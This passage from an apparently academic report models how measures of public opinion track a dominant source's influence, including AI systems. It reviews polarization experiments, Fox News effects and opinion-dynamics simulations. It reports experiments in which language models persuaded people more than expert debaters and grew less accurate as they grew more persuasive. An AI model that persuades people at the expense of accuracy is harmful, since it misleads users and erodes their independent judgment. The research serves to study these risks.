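With 1% of the population on one side and 99% on the other, *T*² is 0.0995*c*, while the formula with fractionalization gives only 0.0198*c*. Esteban and Ray note that the formula tends to underestimate conflict over private prizes. The 1% have a 9% chance of winning because each of them has far more to gain and so fights harder. In the game, everyone also has the same cost of effort. Owners who could hire lawyers, lobbyists or automated security would have better odds than 9%.

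Consumer demand is the third economic route. In Kulveit and colleagues' argument, firms serve people partly because people decide what to buy. If shoppers increasingly take an AI system's recommendation, the influence passes to whoever determines the recommendation, and *r* is again the natural measure. But firms respond to money rather than to heads, so each person's *r* should count in proportion to their spending:

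$$r_{\text{spending}} = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

where *wᵢ* is person *i*'s share of all spending. Suppose that a tenth of buyers account for half of spending and follow recommendations with probability 0.6, and that the rest do so with probability 0.1. The plain average is 0.15, but the average weighted by spending is 0.35. Entropy of purchases would be a poor substitute because a system that steers each customer towards a different product can leave it unchanged.

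As with officials who follow AI recommendations, a high value does not always indicate a loss. It does if people follow the system's recommendations even when it makes them for a reason unrelated to the buyer's wishes, such as a higher commission. Firms then gain more by getting the system to recommend their products than by pleasing customers. It is still a conjecture that this would weaken firms' dependence on people as much as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

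### From mechanism to measure

In the table below, "derived" means that the measure follows from an explicit model. It doesn't mean that the model describes any real society.

| Mechanism | Measure | Derived | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government does what the majority wants | Share in favour; *r* for the source's control over it | Range of issues the source can decide | Governments follow majorities |
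| Voters correct a source's errors | *r* compared with *r** = 1 − 1/(2*p*); *n_eff* for lost independence | Both formulas, from the copying model | Everyone copies with the same probability and not from each other |
| Camps fight over public goods | Esteban–Ray index, exponent 1 | Yes, approximately (Esteban and Ray) | Cohesion and stakes stay fixed |
| Groups fight over private gains | Fractionalization of the groups that would share the prize | Yes, approximately; poor for very unequal groups | All groups have the same cost of effort |
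| People must unite to resist | Share who object, with ER or average distance between their camps | No | Hostility between camps prevents joint action |
| Society needs alternatives to correct errors | Entropy, with the number of positions still in use | Importance of rare positions, from a contact model | New ideas spread only from people who already hold them |
| Voters demand redistribution as labour income falls | Share in favour, and *r* | Reaction shrinks by the factor 1 − *r* | Job losses raise support |
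| Consumers steer firms | *r* weighted by spending | Weighting, if firms respond to revenue | Firms then depend less on people |

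## Evidence from politics and the economy

A model can show which measure of opinion an outcome would depend on if people behaved as the model assumes, but testing that assumption requires data. Simple comparisons between countries rarely settle the question, because polarized or diverse countries also differ from others in income, history and institutions. Experiments and natural experiments are more reliable. There are many on dislike between supporters of different parties and on persuasion by AI, fewer on diversity, and apparently none on whether shifts in opinion change how much influence people keep over an automated economy.

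### Experiments on dislike between parties

Many political scientists have expected people who detest the other party to excuse almost anything that keeps it out of power, and surveys partly support this. Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues (2021), in *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms*, used American surveys from 2012 and 2019. In 2019, under a Republican president, Republicans who strongly disliked Democrats tended to oppose constitutional limits on government, while Democrats who strongly disliked Republicans supported them. In 2012, under a Democratic president, the pattern was reversed. A national average of dislike therefore has no fixed relationship with support for limits on power, because the direction of the relationship depends on whether a person's own party is in power.

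Surveys also can't show that dislike causes anything, so Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, changed it experimentally. They ran five experiments with 12,341 Americans in total. In four of them, participants played three rounds of a trust game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to send to the other, the experimenter triples that amount, and the other player decides how much to send back. Participants were the receivers and believed the sender supported the other party. Some met a generous sender in every round, and others met one who sent nothing and seemed to distrust them because of their party.

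Generous senders made participants much warmer towards the other party, enough to reverse about three decades of rising dislike. Participants also felt less uncomfortable about mixing with its supporters. But neither their support for democratic norms nor their willingness to hold politicians to account changed. Those who had grown warmer reacted much like everyone else when shown how their own member of Congress had voted. The fifth experiment replaced the game with corrections of false beliefs about the other party and a task about cross-party friendship, and had the same result. Broockman and colleagues argue that people judging a real politician have more relevant things to consider than how they feel about parties in general.

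Voelkel, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes*, came to a similar conclusion after testing three treatments on 8,385 people. Conversation doesn't seem to improve these attitudes either. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats and Republicans for video calls. Talking about their idea of a perfect day temporarily reduced dislike, but support for democratic norms did not change.

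These treatments may all have been too similar. Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues ran a broader test in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024). They invited proposals from academics and activists, received 252, and tested the 25 most promising on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. All scales in the table run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Average without treatment | Treatments that reduced it | Effect left after two weeks |
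|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of the other party | 68.1 | 23 of 25 | 32% |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 26.5 | 6 of 25 | 7% |
| Support for partisan violence | 10.8 | 5 of 25 | 53% |
| Support for undemocratic candidates of one's own party | 52.5 | 6 of 25 | 42% |

The average treatment reduced dislike by 5.0 points and the best one by 10.5. The largest reduction in support for undemocratic practices was 5.8 points, and the largest in support for violence was 2.8. Some treatments moved the outcomes in opposite directions. A text describing most Democrats and Republicans as an "exhausted majority" tired of conflict reduced dislike by 10.2 points but increased support for undemocratic practices. Telling people how few of their opponents favour such practices reduced that support the most.

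Across the 25 treatments, effects on dislike had a correlation of 0.56 with effects on support for undemocratic candidates, 0.25 for undemocratic practices and −0.02 for violence. Academics asked to forecast the results had expected 0.46 for both practices and violence. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that dislike matters when people vote because deserting one's own candidate helps the other party, but matters less when people judge an action in the abstract.

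The contrast is plausible, but the estimates are rough. If we treat the 25 treatments as a random sample, the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.6 for undemocratic practices and from 0.2 to 0.8 for undemocratic candidates. These results are fairly good evidence of some link between dislike and votes for undemocratic candidates, but they don't establish that the link with undemocratic practices is weaker.

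All these experiments only reduced dislike, so they can't rule out that rising hostility does damage that a brief exercise doesn't undo. They also changed individuals' feelings while the rest of the country stayed the same. If a whole electorate became less hostile, politicians might campaign differently and parties might choose other candidates, and no survey experiment would detect this. A coupled model needs the effect of the national level of hostility, but nobody has manipulated hostility at that level.

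### Other countries

The American results may not hold elsewhere. In the largest test, Harteveld, Berntzen and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of nine democracies. One group read that supporters of their favourite and least favourite parties have a lot in common, and then had to list at least three similarities. This increased warmth towards the disliked party's supporters by 3 to 10 points in six countries. Across all nine, on average, people became less willing to discriminate against political opponents and slightly more supportive of democratic norms, including their opponents' right to stand in elections. Support for aggression, satisfaction with democracy and the intention to vote didn't change.

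In the University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?*, Berntzen presents the study as proof that polarization weakens support for democratic norms, but the results vary by country. The exercise had little effect on these attitudes in the United States, and in Italy several of them moved in the opposite direction from the one expected. In Brazil support for undemocratic norms fell slightly even though dislike had not changed, so the exercise may affect attitudes in some way other than by changing dislike. A third group wrote about differences between the parties, which was meant to increase hostility but did not. Berntzen also compares the effects of 3 to 10 points with the rise in American polarization over recent decades, but Voelkel and colleagues put that rise at 21.9 points between 1978 and 2016, more than twice the largest of these effects.

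Comparisons across countries cover political change as well as attitudes. Orhan (2022) studied elections in dozens of countries and found that democracy declined more where supporters of rival parties disliked each other more, while the distance between people on the issues had no clear relationship with decline. That would favour ratings of parties over variance or the Esteban–Ray index. But causation could also run the other way, since a government that attacks courts and newspapers gives its opponents reasons to hate it. The review *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?* finds little evidence of a direct link in the United States. Vanagt, in *From Partisan Hearts to Cynical Minds*, argues that dislike is a symptom of other factors that also affect support for democracy, some positively and some negatively. If so, changing dislike alone would have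 little effect on support for democracy, and the correlation between the two would depend on which factor dominated.

### Votes for undemocratic candidates

Graham and Svolik (2020) studied another kind of polarization, the distance between people's policy views. In their theory, voters care about both policy and democracy, so they punish a candidate who breaks democratic rules only if the alternative isn't too far from their own views. Slightly simplified, a voter at position *x* stays with an offending candidate at *x₁*, whose opponent is at *x₂*, if

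$$(x-x_2)^2-(x-x_1)^2 > k$$

where *k* is the weight of democracy relative to policy. The four test populations show what this implies. Suppose that *k* is 0.3, the offending candidate is at 0.75 and the opponent at 0.25. The offender then keeps only voters above 0.8. If the candidates move apart to 0 and 1, the cutoff falls to 0.65.

| Votes for the candidate nearer the source | Spread | Two camps | With the source | Against the source |
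|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither candidate breaks the rules | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| This candidate does, platforms 0.25 and 0.75 | 20 | 50 | 90 | 0 |
| This candidate does, platforms 0 and 1 | 40 | 50 | 100 | 0 |

Voters in Two camps tolerate the offence and voters in Spread don't, as one would expect if polarization protects undemocratic politicians. But voters in With the source also tolerate it, although the ER is only 0.09, because they are far from the opponent. In this theory, the result depends on the share of voters near the midpoint between the candidates. Polarization is a good proxy for that share only when the candidates are on either side of a fairly balanced public.

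To test the theory, Graham and Svolik asked 1,691 Americans to choose 16 times between two invented candidates for a state legislature, whose parties, policies and other characteristics varied randomly. In some choices, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as ignoring unfavourable court rulings or prosecuting journalists. That reduced the candidate's share of the vote from 50.0% to 38.3%. When that candidate belonged to the respondent's own party and the opponent didn't, support fell only from 63.1% to 54.8%, a loss of about 13% of the candidate's supporters. Respondents punished candidates more severely for underpaying taxes or having affairs.

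Because the researchers also randomised the candidates' policies, they could directly test how the distance between the two platforms affected voters. About 16% of voters abandoned an offender whose policies were equivalent to the opponent's, and considerably fewer did so when the policies were as far apart as possible. The evidence on polarization among voters is weaker. Graham and Svolik simulated electorates by reweighting the respondents, and an offender lost 12.9 points among centrists but only 3.0 among people with extreme views. The confidence interval for the second figure runs from −4 to 11, so the two groups may differ less than these estimates suggest.

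Graham and Svolik also studied a case with real votes. On the eve of a 2017 special election for Congress in Montana, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Most postal voters had already voted. In 87 precincts, Graham and Svolik compared the shift in the vote since 2016 among postal voters with the shift among people who voted on the day. The assault reduced Gianforte's vote share by about 3.6 points, and by less in more Republican precincts, but he still won. The case suggests that the invented elections are not misleading, although an assault differs somewhat from an attack on democratic rules, and partisan strength in a precinct is not the same as polarization.

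The results on dislike and on policy distance are compatible. Reducing a voter's dislike of the other party does not change either party's policies, so the voter may still give up almost as much by abandoning their own party. A model of public tolerance for undemocratic leaders should therefore include the distance between platforms and the share of voters in the middle. It may also need a smaller, separate term for dislike.

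### Ethnic divisions and conflict

Esteban and Ray's conflict theorem implies that polarization should predict fights over public goods, and fractionalization should predict fights over money. They and Laura Mayoral tested this in *Ethnicity and Conflict* (2012) with data for 138 countries from 1960 to 2008. They calculated the indices for ethnic groups and measured the distance between groups by how much their languages differ. In an otherwise average country, the chance of an armed conflict with at least 25 deaths was 13% at the 20th percentile of polarization and 29% at the 80th. For fractionalization, the chances at the same percentiles were 12% and 25%.

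They also tested whether each index matters under the conditions the theorem implies. They used oil reserves as a sign that groups were fighting over private gains, and the lack of political and religious freedom as a sign of public stakes, because without those freedoms whoever rules has more control over how others live. Polarization mattered more where the stakes were public, and fractionalization mattered more where they were private. This result supports the theory more strongly than the basic correlations do, because an omitted factor would be unlikely to produce the same pattern.

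Still, ethnic groups are not randomly distributed across countries. Empires drew borders, past wars moved people, and languages merge where states have lasted a long time. The outcome is also quite different from those in a disempowerment model. A threshold of 25 deaths captures violent struggles between groups, but people could lose influence to AI systems without violence.

### Diversity and public goods

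Ethnic diversity often goes with worse public services. *Public Goods and Ethnic Divisions* (Alesina, Baqir and Easterly, 1999) found that more ethnically fragmented American cities spent a smaller share of their budgets on schools, roads, sewers and rubbish collection. *Ethnic Diversity, Social Sanctions, and Public Goods in Kenya* (Miguel and Gugerty, 2005) studied primary schools in western Kenya that depended on contributions from parents. Schools in areas of average diversity raised about 20% less per pupil than schools in ethnically uniform areas. The ethnic mix of these areas dated largely from settlement long before the schools existed, so poor schools are unlikely to have caused the diversity.

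The effect isn't universal, however. In *Tribe or Nation?* (2004), Miguel compared the Kenyan area with a similar one across the border in Tanzania, where the government had spent decades promoting a national language and identity. In the Tanzanian area, diversity was not associated with worse schools. The study compares only two areas, which also differ in other ways, but it suggests that the effect of diversity depends on politics.

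The best evidence on diversity comes from Indonesia, where the government moved about two million people to hundreds of new villages, mostly in the 1980s. Officials paid little attention to ethnic balance when they filled the villages, so the mix varied partly by chance. *Unity in Diversity?* (Bazzi, Gaduh and colleagues, 2019) found that villages with many small groups integrated well. More families spoke the national language at home, and more people married outside their group. In villages with a few large groups, people kept their ethnic identities and integrated less. Public goods and conflict followed a similar pattern.

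This is one of the few studies in which something close to chance changed the aggregate itself, instead of the feelings of individuals. It also confirms that diversity and polarization can have opposite effects on the same outcome. (The study concerns villages of newcomers who all needed to get along, which probably favoured integration.)

### From ethnic groups to opinions

A modeller who wants to apply these findings to opinions needs to know why ethnic diversity matters. One possibility is that different groups want different things. *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?* (Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues, 2007) tested this by having 300 residents of Kampala, the Ugandan capital, play games for money. It found no evidence that people of the same group had more similar tastes or were more generous to one another. People from the same group cooperated because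 they expected cooperation in return, and they could more easily find and punish someone who let them down.

These advantages depend on social ties, but two strangers who agree that "Government should hand more decisions to AI systems" have no such tie and often don't know that they agree. People can also change an opinion within minutes, but they rarely change their ethnic group. So the finding that ethnic fractionalization reduces school funding is very weak evidence that diverse opinions would do the same.

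Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017) measured the relationship between groups and opinions directly. For *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity*, they used answers to the World Values Survey, which covers attitudes to family, religion, politics and much else. Their central quantity is the share of diversity in answers that lies between ethnic groups:

$$\text{overlap} = 1 - \frac{\text{average } F \text{ within groups}}{F \text{ in the whole population}}$$

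In Spread, *F* is 0.80. If two parties are each spread evenly over the scale, *F* within each party is also 0.80 and the overlap is zero. If they divide at the midpoint and share the neutral people equally, *F* within each party is 0.64 and the overlap is 0.20.

The overlap between ethnicity and values is only a few per cent in most countries. Members of the same ethnic group disagree with one another almost as much as people in the country as a whole do, and countries with many ethnic groups don't have more diverse values than others. But where the overlap was larger, civil conflict was more common and public goods were worse. These are correlations across countries, so they are suggestive at best. They imply that a diversity score for opinions is the wrong variable for predicting conflict, and that surveys should record whether opinions differ between groups that can organise.

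### Fox News and votes

A great advantage of the evidence on source influence is that some of it concerns actual elections. Fox News started in October 1996, and by the 2000 presidential election about a fifth of the American towns that DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) studied in *The Fox News Effect* had it on cable. Which towns got it early depended largely on negotiations with cable companies. After adjusting for differences between towns, DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it.

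That is the average effect across everybody in a town, most of whom didn't watch Fox. Dividing it by the share who watched gives the effect on viewers, but estimates of that share vary a lot. Depending on the estimate, Fox persuaded between 3% and 28% of viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican to do so.

The study estimates the effect of adding a source, not of an existing source changing its position, so its estimate isn't exactly the responsiveness *r*. Cable companies may also have favoured towns that were already moving to the right, although earlier voting trends gave little sign of this. Even so, a swing of half a point would have decided several close American elections.

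### Persuasion by conversational AI

Unlike a television channel, a chatbot can answer a user's particular objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which were instructed to argue for a particular view on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Those who talked to the most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved 11.8 points further towards its view than people who had no persuasive conversation. Other leading models at the time shifted people by 8.6 to 10.5 points.

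Conversation with the model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. Giving the model information about the user's views or background added less than half a point, a small effect given the concern about personalised propaganda. Telling it to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

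Larger models persuaded people somewhat better, but training mattered at least as much. When the researchers trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several replies, a small open model improved from about 6 to 9 points and matched a much larger commercial one. This matters for measures based on a dominant source because, if small organisations can produce equally persuasive systems, the owner of the largest model has no monopoly on persuasion, though it may still have by far the largest audience.

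*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people in experiments covering 18,978 conversations. Some of the human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | Advantage of AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
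| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and still did worse than the AI. The main reason seems to be speed. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI may therefore be much less persuasive to people who read only a sentence or two of each answer.

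Elections are a harder test because voters already know the candidates. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, ran experiments during campaigns in three countries. In the United States in 2024, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point preference scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025, opposition voters moved about 10 points. The difference suggests that intense partisanship limits how far a source can shift preferences, though American voters' long familiarity with Trump may also have played a part. These figures measure stated preferences, and the researchers did not check how participants voted.

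These results can provide a rough value for *r*. Rearranging the copying model on a numerical scale gives

$$r = \frac{\bar{x}-\mu}{x_M-\mu}$$

Suppose people would average 0.50 without the source, the AI argues for 1, and a conversation moves the average to 0.60. Then *r* is 0.10/0.50 = 0.20, slightly above the threshold *r** of 0.17, at which voters who are right 60% of the time on their own can no longer overrule a source that is wrong. This does not show that electorates are already past the threshold, because the estimate applies to people who have just had one conversation, on an issue where they heard no reply from the other side.

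### Duration and choice

Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. The initial effect was about 10 points, so roughly 4 points remain, which reduces *r* in the example from 0.20 to 0.08. This is quite durable for a single short conversation, and more durable than most effects in the megastudy on parties, where two thirds of the change in dislike disappeared within two weeks. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or reach a ceiling, or whether repetition would make people wary.

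In ordinary life, people choose whom they listen to. For *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2022) paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for up to seven hours a week in September 2020. The viewers learned different facts and changed some of their opinions. When the payments ended, most of them went back to Fox, and most of the effects faded. A source can thus strongly affect people who would not otherwise choose it, so a modeller can infer little about its actual influence from that effect.

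The same problem affects every AI experiment described here, because the participants were paid to take part. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) includes the cost of getting people to pay attention. It estimates that persuading one voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaign methods, but ordinary methods are easier to scale. That estimate is for a campaign that has to find its audience. For a general assistant, which already has an audience, chat logs and other data on ordinary use would be more relevant evidence.

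### Comparing the evidence

Comparing effect sizes is not enough to choose between the families of measures, because the experiments differ in what they changed (a whole population or one person) and what they recorded (an answer, an action or a change in who holds power).

| Evidence | What varied | Outcome | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depolarization experiments, United States | One person's dislike | Stated attitudes | Dislike down 5 points on average; little change in democratic norms |
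| Candidate choice | Invented candidates' positions | Hypothetical votes | Offender loses 11.7 points, fewer if platforms are far apart |
| Ethnic polarization | Countries, not at random | Armed conflict | Risk rises from 13% to 29% |
| Indonesian resettlement | Mix of groups in a village, partly by chance | Integration, public goods, conflict | Better with many small groups, worse with a few large ones |
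| Fox News | Availability in a town | Real votes | 0.4 to 0.7 points |
| AI conversations on issues | One person's conversation | Stated attitudes | About 9 to 14 points at once; about 4 after a month for GPT-4o |

The evidence on Fox News comes closest to what a coupled model requires, because the channel reached whole towns and the outcome was votes. The estimate therefore includes people who heard the channel's arguments from neighbours. AI conversations have a far larger effect per person, but their effect on a population depends on how many people have them. If 4 points of the effect remain after a month, 10% to 18% of adults would need to have such a conversation to move average opinion as much as Fox moved votes. For an American presidential race, the share would be at least two and a half times as large, assuming the same fraction of the effect remains. If rival systems argue for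 opposite sides, part of the effect cancels out.

For polarization, there is good evidence that policy distance makes voters more tolerant of undemocratic candidates, but little evidence from experiments in the United States that partisan dislike makes them reject democracy itself. Ethnic polarization has larger effects on conflict, but it measures a different kind of division. There is almost no evidence that diversity of opinion affects political outcomes, since the studies of public goods concern ethnic groups.

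A source that persuades people may also change the diversity and polarization of their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who initially agreed less with the stance and 3.7 points among those who agreed more, partly because people who already agreed had less room to move. A single popular system could therefore bring opponents closer to supporters, reducing both the variance of opinion and its distance from the source. Researchers using data from such a period might then attribute a political change to falling polarization when the source had caused it.

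### The missing economic evidence

None of these studies measures human influence over the economy. The closest is the fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. They also cite work in which AI persuaded people to make purchases. This is some evidence that a source can direct what people do with their money, the first step of the argument about consumer demand. One-off gifts to charity can't show whether firms then attend less to consumers.

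The argument about redistribution has a larger gap in its evidence. It requires that people who lose work to AI demand a larger share of its profits, that a source weakens this demand, and that governments therefore redistribute less. Persuasion experiments make the second step plausible, but nobody has followed all three in one population. The steps might not combine as expected, since someone who has just lost a job may be much harder to persuade than a participant with no personal stake.

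School funding in Kenya and conflicts over oil involve economic outcomes, but the divisions are between ethnic groups, and people still did the work and paid the taxes. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned about what happens when work and tax revenue no longer depend on people. Past data contain few such cases, except perhaps some oil states, so a modeller has to treat the economic links as assumptions and report how much the results change when the strength, or even the sign, of those links changes.

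## Testing whether one number is enough

Existing data don't show which measure of public opinion matters for political and economic outcomes, but a modeller can reject some measures without data. If a measure is adequate, any two publics that score the same on it have the same outcome. One pair with the same score but different outcomes is therefore enough to rule the measure out for that outcome, at least as the only cultural variable in the model.

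### Matched pairs

Entropy has already failed for a referendum, because it is the same in With the source and Against the source. The largest share and ER are also the same in both. If the government instead adopts the position of the median voter, who has half the public on either side, that position is 1 in the first public and 0 in the second, so all three measures fail here too.

The distance to the source, *D*, differs between those two publics but is the same for Spread and Two camps. So *D* alone can't predict how easily a society can settle on a compromise, since people in Two camps would have to move further on average than people in Spread to meet at one position.

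The source share, *S_M*, does better, because it has a different value in each of the four test populations. But four populations are a weak test, and it is easy to find two different populations with the same *S_M*. If 20 out of 100 people hold the source's position, *S_M* is 0.20 whether the other 80 are all at 0 or all at 0.75. Yet the median voter strongly disagrees with the statement in the first case and agrees with it in the second.

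*D* separates this pair, but two populations with the same *D* can vote differently in a referendum. Suppose 60 people disagree with the statement, 20 agree and 20 strongly agree. In the mirror image, 60 agree, 20 disagree and 20 strongly disagree. *D* is 0.50 in both cases, but a referendum on the statement fails in the first and passes in the second.

| Pair | Equal | Different |
|---|---|---|
| With the source, Against the source | *H* 0.20, *S* 0.90, ER 0.09 | Median: 1 and 0 |
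| Spread, Two camps | *D* 0.50 | Average movement needed to agree: 0.30 and 0.50 |
| 20 at the source and 80 at 0, 20 at the source and 80 at 0.75 | *H* 0.31, *S* 0.80, *S_M* 0.20 | Median: 0 and 0.75 |
| 60 mildly against, 60 mildly in favour | *D* 0.50, *H* 0.59, *S* 0.60 | Referendum: fails and passes |

No candidate measure works for every outcome. The share in favour determines the result of a referendum, but it would not show how far people have to move to reach a compromise. The share is the same for a public split equally between 0 and 1 as for one split equally between 0.25 and 0.75, but people in the first have to move twice as far to agree.

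### Axelrod's model with a source

These pairs are snapshots, so testing whether a measure tracks a source's power as opinions change requires a model of how people and the source influence one another. The political scientist Robert Axelrod published a simple one in 1997 to study why cultural differences persist if people become more alike whenever they interact.

Each person in the model has *F* cultural features, such as religion, politics and sport, and each feature has *q* possible options, called traits. (Here *F* is not fractionalization, and *q* without a subscript is not a share of people.) Everyone starts with random traits. González-Avella, Cosenza and colleagues (2008), in *Spontaneous ordering against an external field in nonequilibrium systems*, add a source with fixed traits of its own and repeat three steps:

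1. Pick a person at random.
2. With probability *B*, that person meets the source. Otherwise they meet another person.
3. Count the traits the two have in common. If they share *d* of the *F* traits, then with probability *d*/*F* the person copies one trait on which they differ.

The probability *B* is the strength of the source and works much like an attention share. Suppose there are three features, the source has traits (2, 5, 1) and Anna has (2, 4, 7). They share one trait out of three, so a meeting changes Anna with probability 1/3. If she copies the 5, she shares two traits with the source, and the next meeting changes her with probability 2/3. Ben has (3, 4, 7) and shares nothing with the source, so it can't influence him however often they meet. But if he meets Carla, who has (3, 5, 7), and copies her 5, the source can then influence him too.

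The process stops when any two people who can meet are either identical or have nothing in common. González-Avella and colleagues then record the largest share, *S*, the source share, *S_M*, and the difference between them:

$$\sigma = S - S_M$$

*σ* is 0 if the biggest group has the source's culture and positive if another group is bigger. In the test populations, it is 0 for Spread, Two camps and With the source, and 0.90 for Against the source. Because *σ* is the same for a public that has rallied to the source and one that is evenly spread, it is better to report *S* and *S_M* separately.

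### Three phases

González-Avella and colleagues simulated 2,500 people with ten features each, where anyone could meet anyone. The outcome depends on the source's strength and on *q*, the number of options per feature:

- With few options, the largest group adopts the source's culture, so *σ* is 0.
- With more options, most people still come to share one culture, but it has nothing in common with the source's, and *σ* is positive.
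- With more than about 10,000 options, people start out with so little in common that society stays in small fragments, and both *S* and *S_M* are close to 0.

When the source is very strong, one can calculate roughly where the largest group stops being the source's. A person differs from the source on any one feature with probability 1 − 1/*q*, and on all of them with probability (1 − 1/*q*)^*F*. Everyone else has at least one trait in common with the source and meets it so often that they soon become identical to it. The source share is therefore

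$$S_M \approx 1 - \left(1-\frac{1}{q}\right)^F$$

The people who share nothing with the source also share nothing with its converts, so nobody can draw them in any more. But they can still influence one another, and in time they merge into one group of size 1 − *S_M*. The two groups are equal when each has half the population:

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{q^*}\right)^F = \frac{1}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad q^* = \frac{1}{1-(1/2)^{1/F}}$$

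For *F* = 10 this gives 14.9, or about 15, which agrees well with the simulations. The boundary is roughly 1.44*F* + 0.5, so it rises almost in proportion to the number of features. The same formulas give the sizes of the groups on either side of it:

| Options per feature, *q* | Source share, *S_M* | Other group | Largest share, *S* | *σ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
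| 24 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

In the rows for 10 and 24 options, the largest share, *S*, is 0.65 and the effective number of opinions is 1.83, so neither *S* nor entropy can distinguish the two societies. But the source has 65% of the population in one and 35% in the other. A researcher who tracked only *S* and saw it rise from 0.50 to 0.90 might conclude that the source was taking over when it was losing nearly everybody.

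Between *q** and 10,000 options, everyone ends up with the source's culture if the source is weak enough (small *B*), but only a minority does if it is strong. The majority have never had enough in common with a strong source to be influenced by it. The model contains no hostility, so their differences from the source are not a sign of rebellion.

### Opinions on a scale

González-Avella and colleagues found similar phases in a model where each person has one opinion between 0 and 1. In this *bounded-confidence* model, two people who meet both move to the midpoint of their opinions, but only if those opinions differ by less than a threshold, which can be thought of as tolerance. The source's opinion stays at 1, and anyone within the threshold who meets it moves halfway towards it.

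Without a source, everyone converges on 0.5 if tolerance is above roughly 0.23. With a tolerance of 0.3, a very strong source reaches only the 30% or so who start above 0.7. They move to 1, and the other 70% form a larger group elsewhere. In general, *S_M* is about equal to the tolerance and everyone else is in the other group, so the source's group is larger only if tolerance exceeds about 0.5.

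A weak source has a different effect in this model than in Axelrod's. When tolerance is well below 0.5 but still high enough for people to agree among themselves, a weak source can end up with almost no followers, because people's influence on each other draws nearly everyone to the middle.

Pineda and Buendía (2014), in *Mass media and heterogeneous bounds of confidence in continuous opinion dynamics*, gave half the population one level of tolerance and half another. They measured the largest group and the source's group separately and counted how often the source won a majority. Mixing tolerant and intolerant people generally helped the source, because intolerant people who already agreed with it kept their opinions and helped draw the others toward it. But with tolerances of around 0.25 and 0.45, a stronger source won majorities less often, because it attracted the people within reach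 so quickly that they lost contact with everyone else.

Two populations can start with the same opinions and face the same sources but end up with different majorities if their tolerance differs. None of the candidate measures includes tolerance.

### Why a stronger source can increase diversity

González-Avella, Cosenza and Tucci had found a few years earlier, in *Nonequilibrium transition induced by mass media in a model for social influence* (2005), that a stronger source can leave more cultures in existence. In their version of Axelrod's model, people on a grid could meet only their nearest neighbours. With ten features and 35 options for each, a society without a source ended up with a single culture, and with a weak source everyone adopted the source's culture. Above a strength of about 0.05, several cultures survived, and their number grew as the source became stronger.

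Peres and Fontanari (2011), in *The media effect in Axelrod's model explained*, suggest starting with the case where people meet only the source. Everyone who shares nothing with it at the start then stays as they are. With five features and five options for each, that is (4/5)⁵, or 33% of the population. If people also meet their neighbours, some of this third gain a trait in common with the source, as Ben did from Carla, and can then copy its other traits. On this explanation, a stronger source preserves existing diversity rather than creating it, because it leaves less time for the meetings between neighbours that would have removed it.

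They also found that the threshold of 0.05 is an artefact of small grids. As the population grows, weaker and weaker sources are enough to prevent complete uniformity. In their simulations, though, more than half the people belonged to a single group with the source's culture, and the rest were in groups of about three. Counting cultural groups would make this society look very diverse even though one source dominates it.

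Peres and Fontanari (2012), in *Revisiting the effect of external fields in Axelrod's model of social dynamics*, report what happens where culture is already fragmented without a source. They put people in a long line, with five features and ten options, and counted the groups per person:

| Source | Groups per person |
|---|---|
| None | 0.48 |
| Extremely weak | 0.38 |
| Very strong, with occasional contact between neighbours | 0.66 |
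| Only the source, no contact between neighbours | 0.79 |

Introducing a source reduces diversity, and strengthening it then increases diversity. Diversity can therefore either fall or rise as source strength increases, even within one model.

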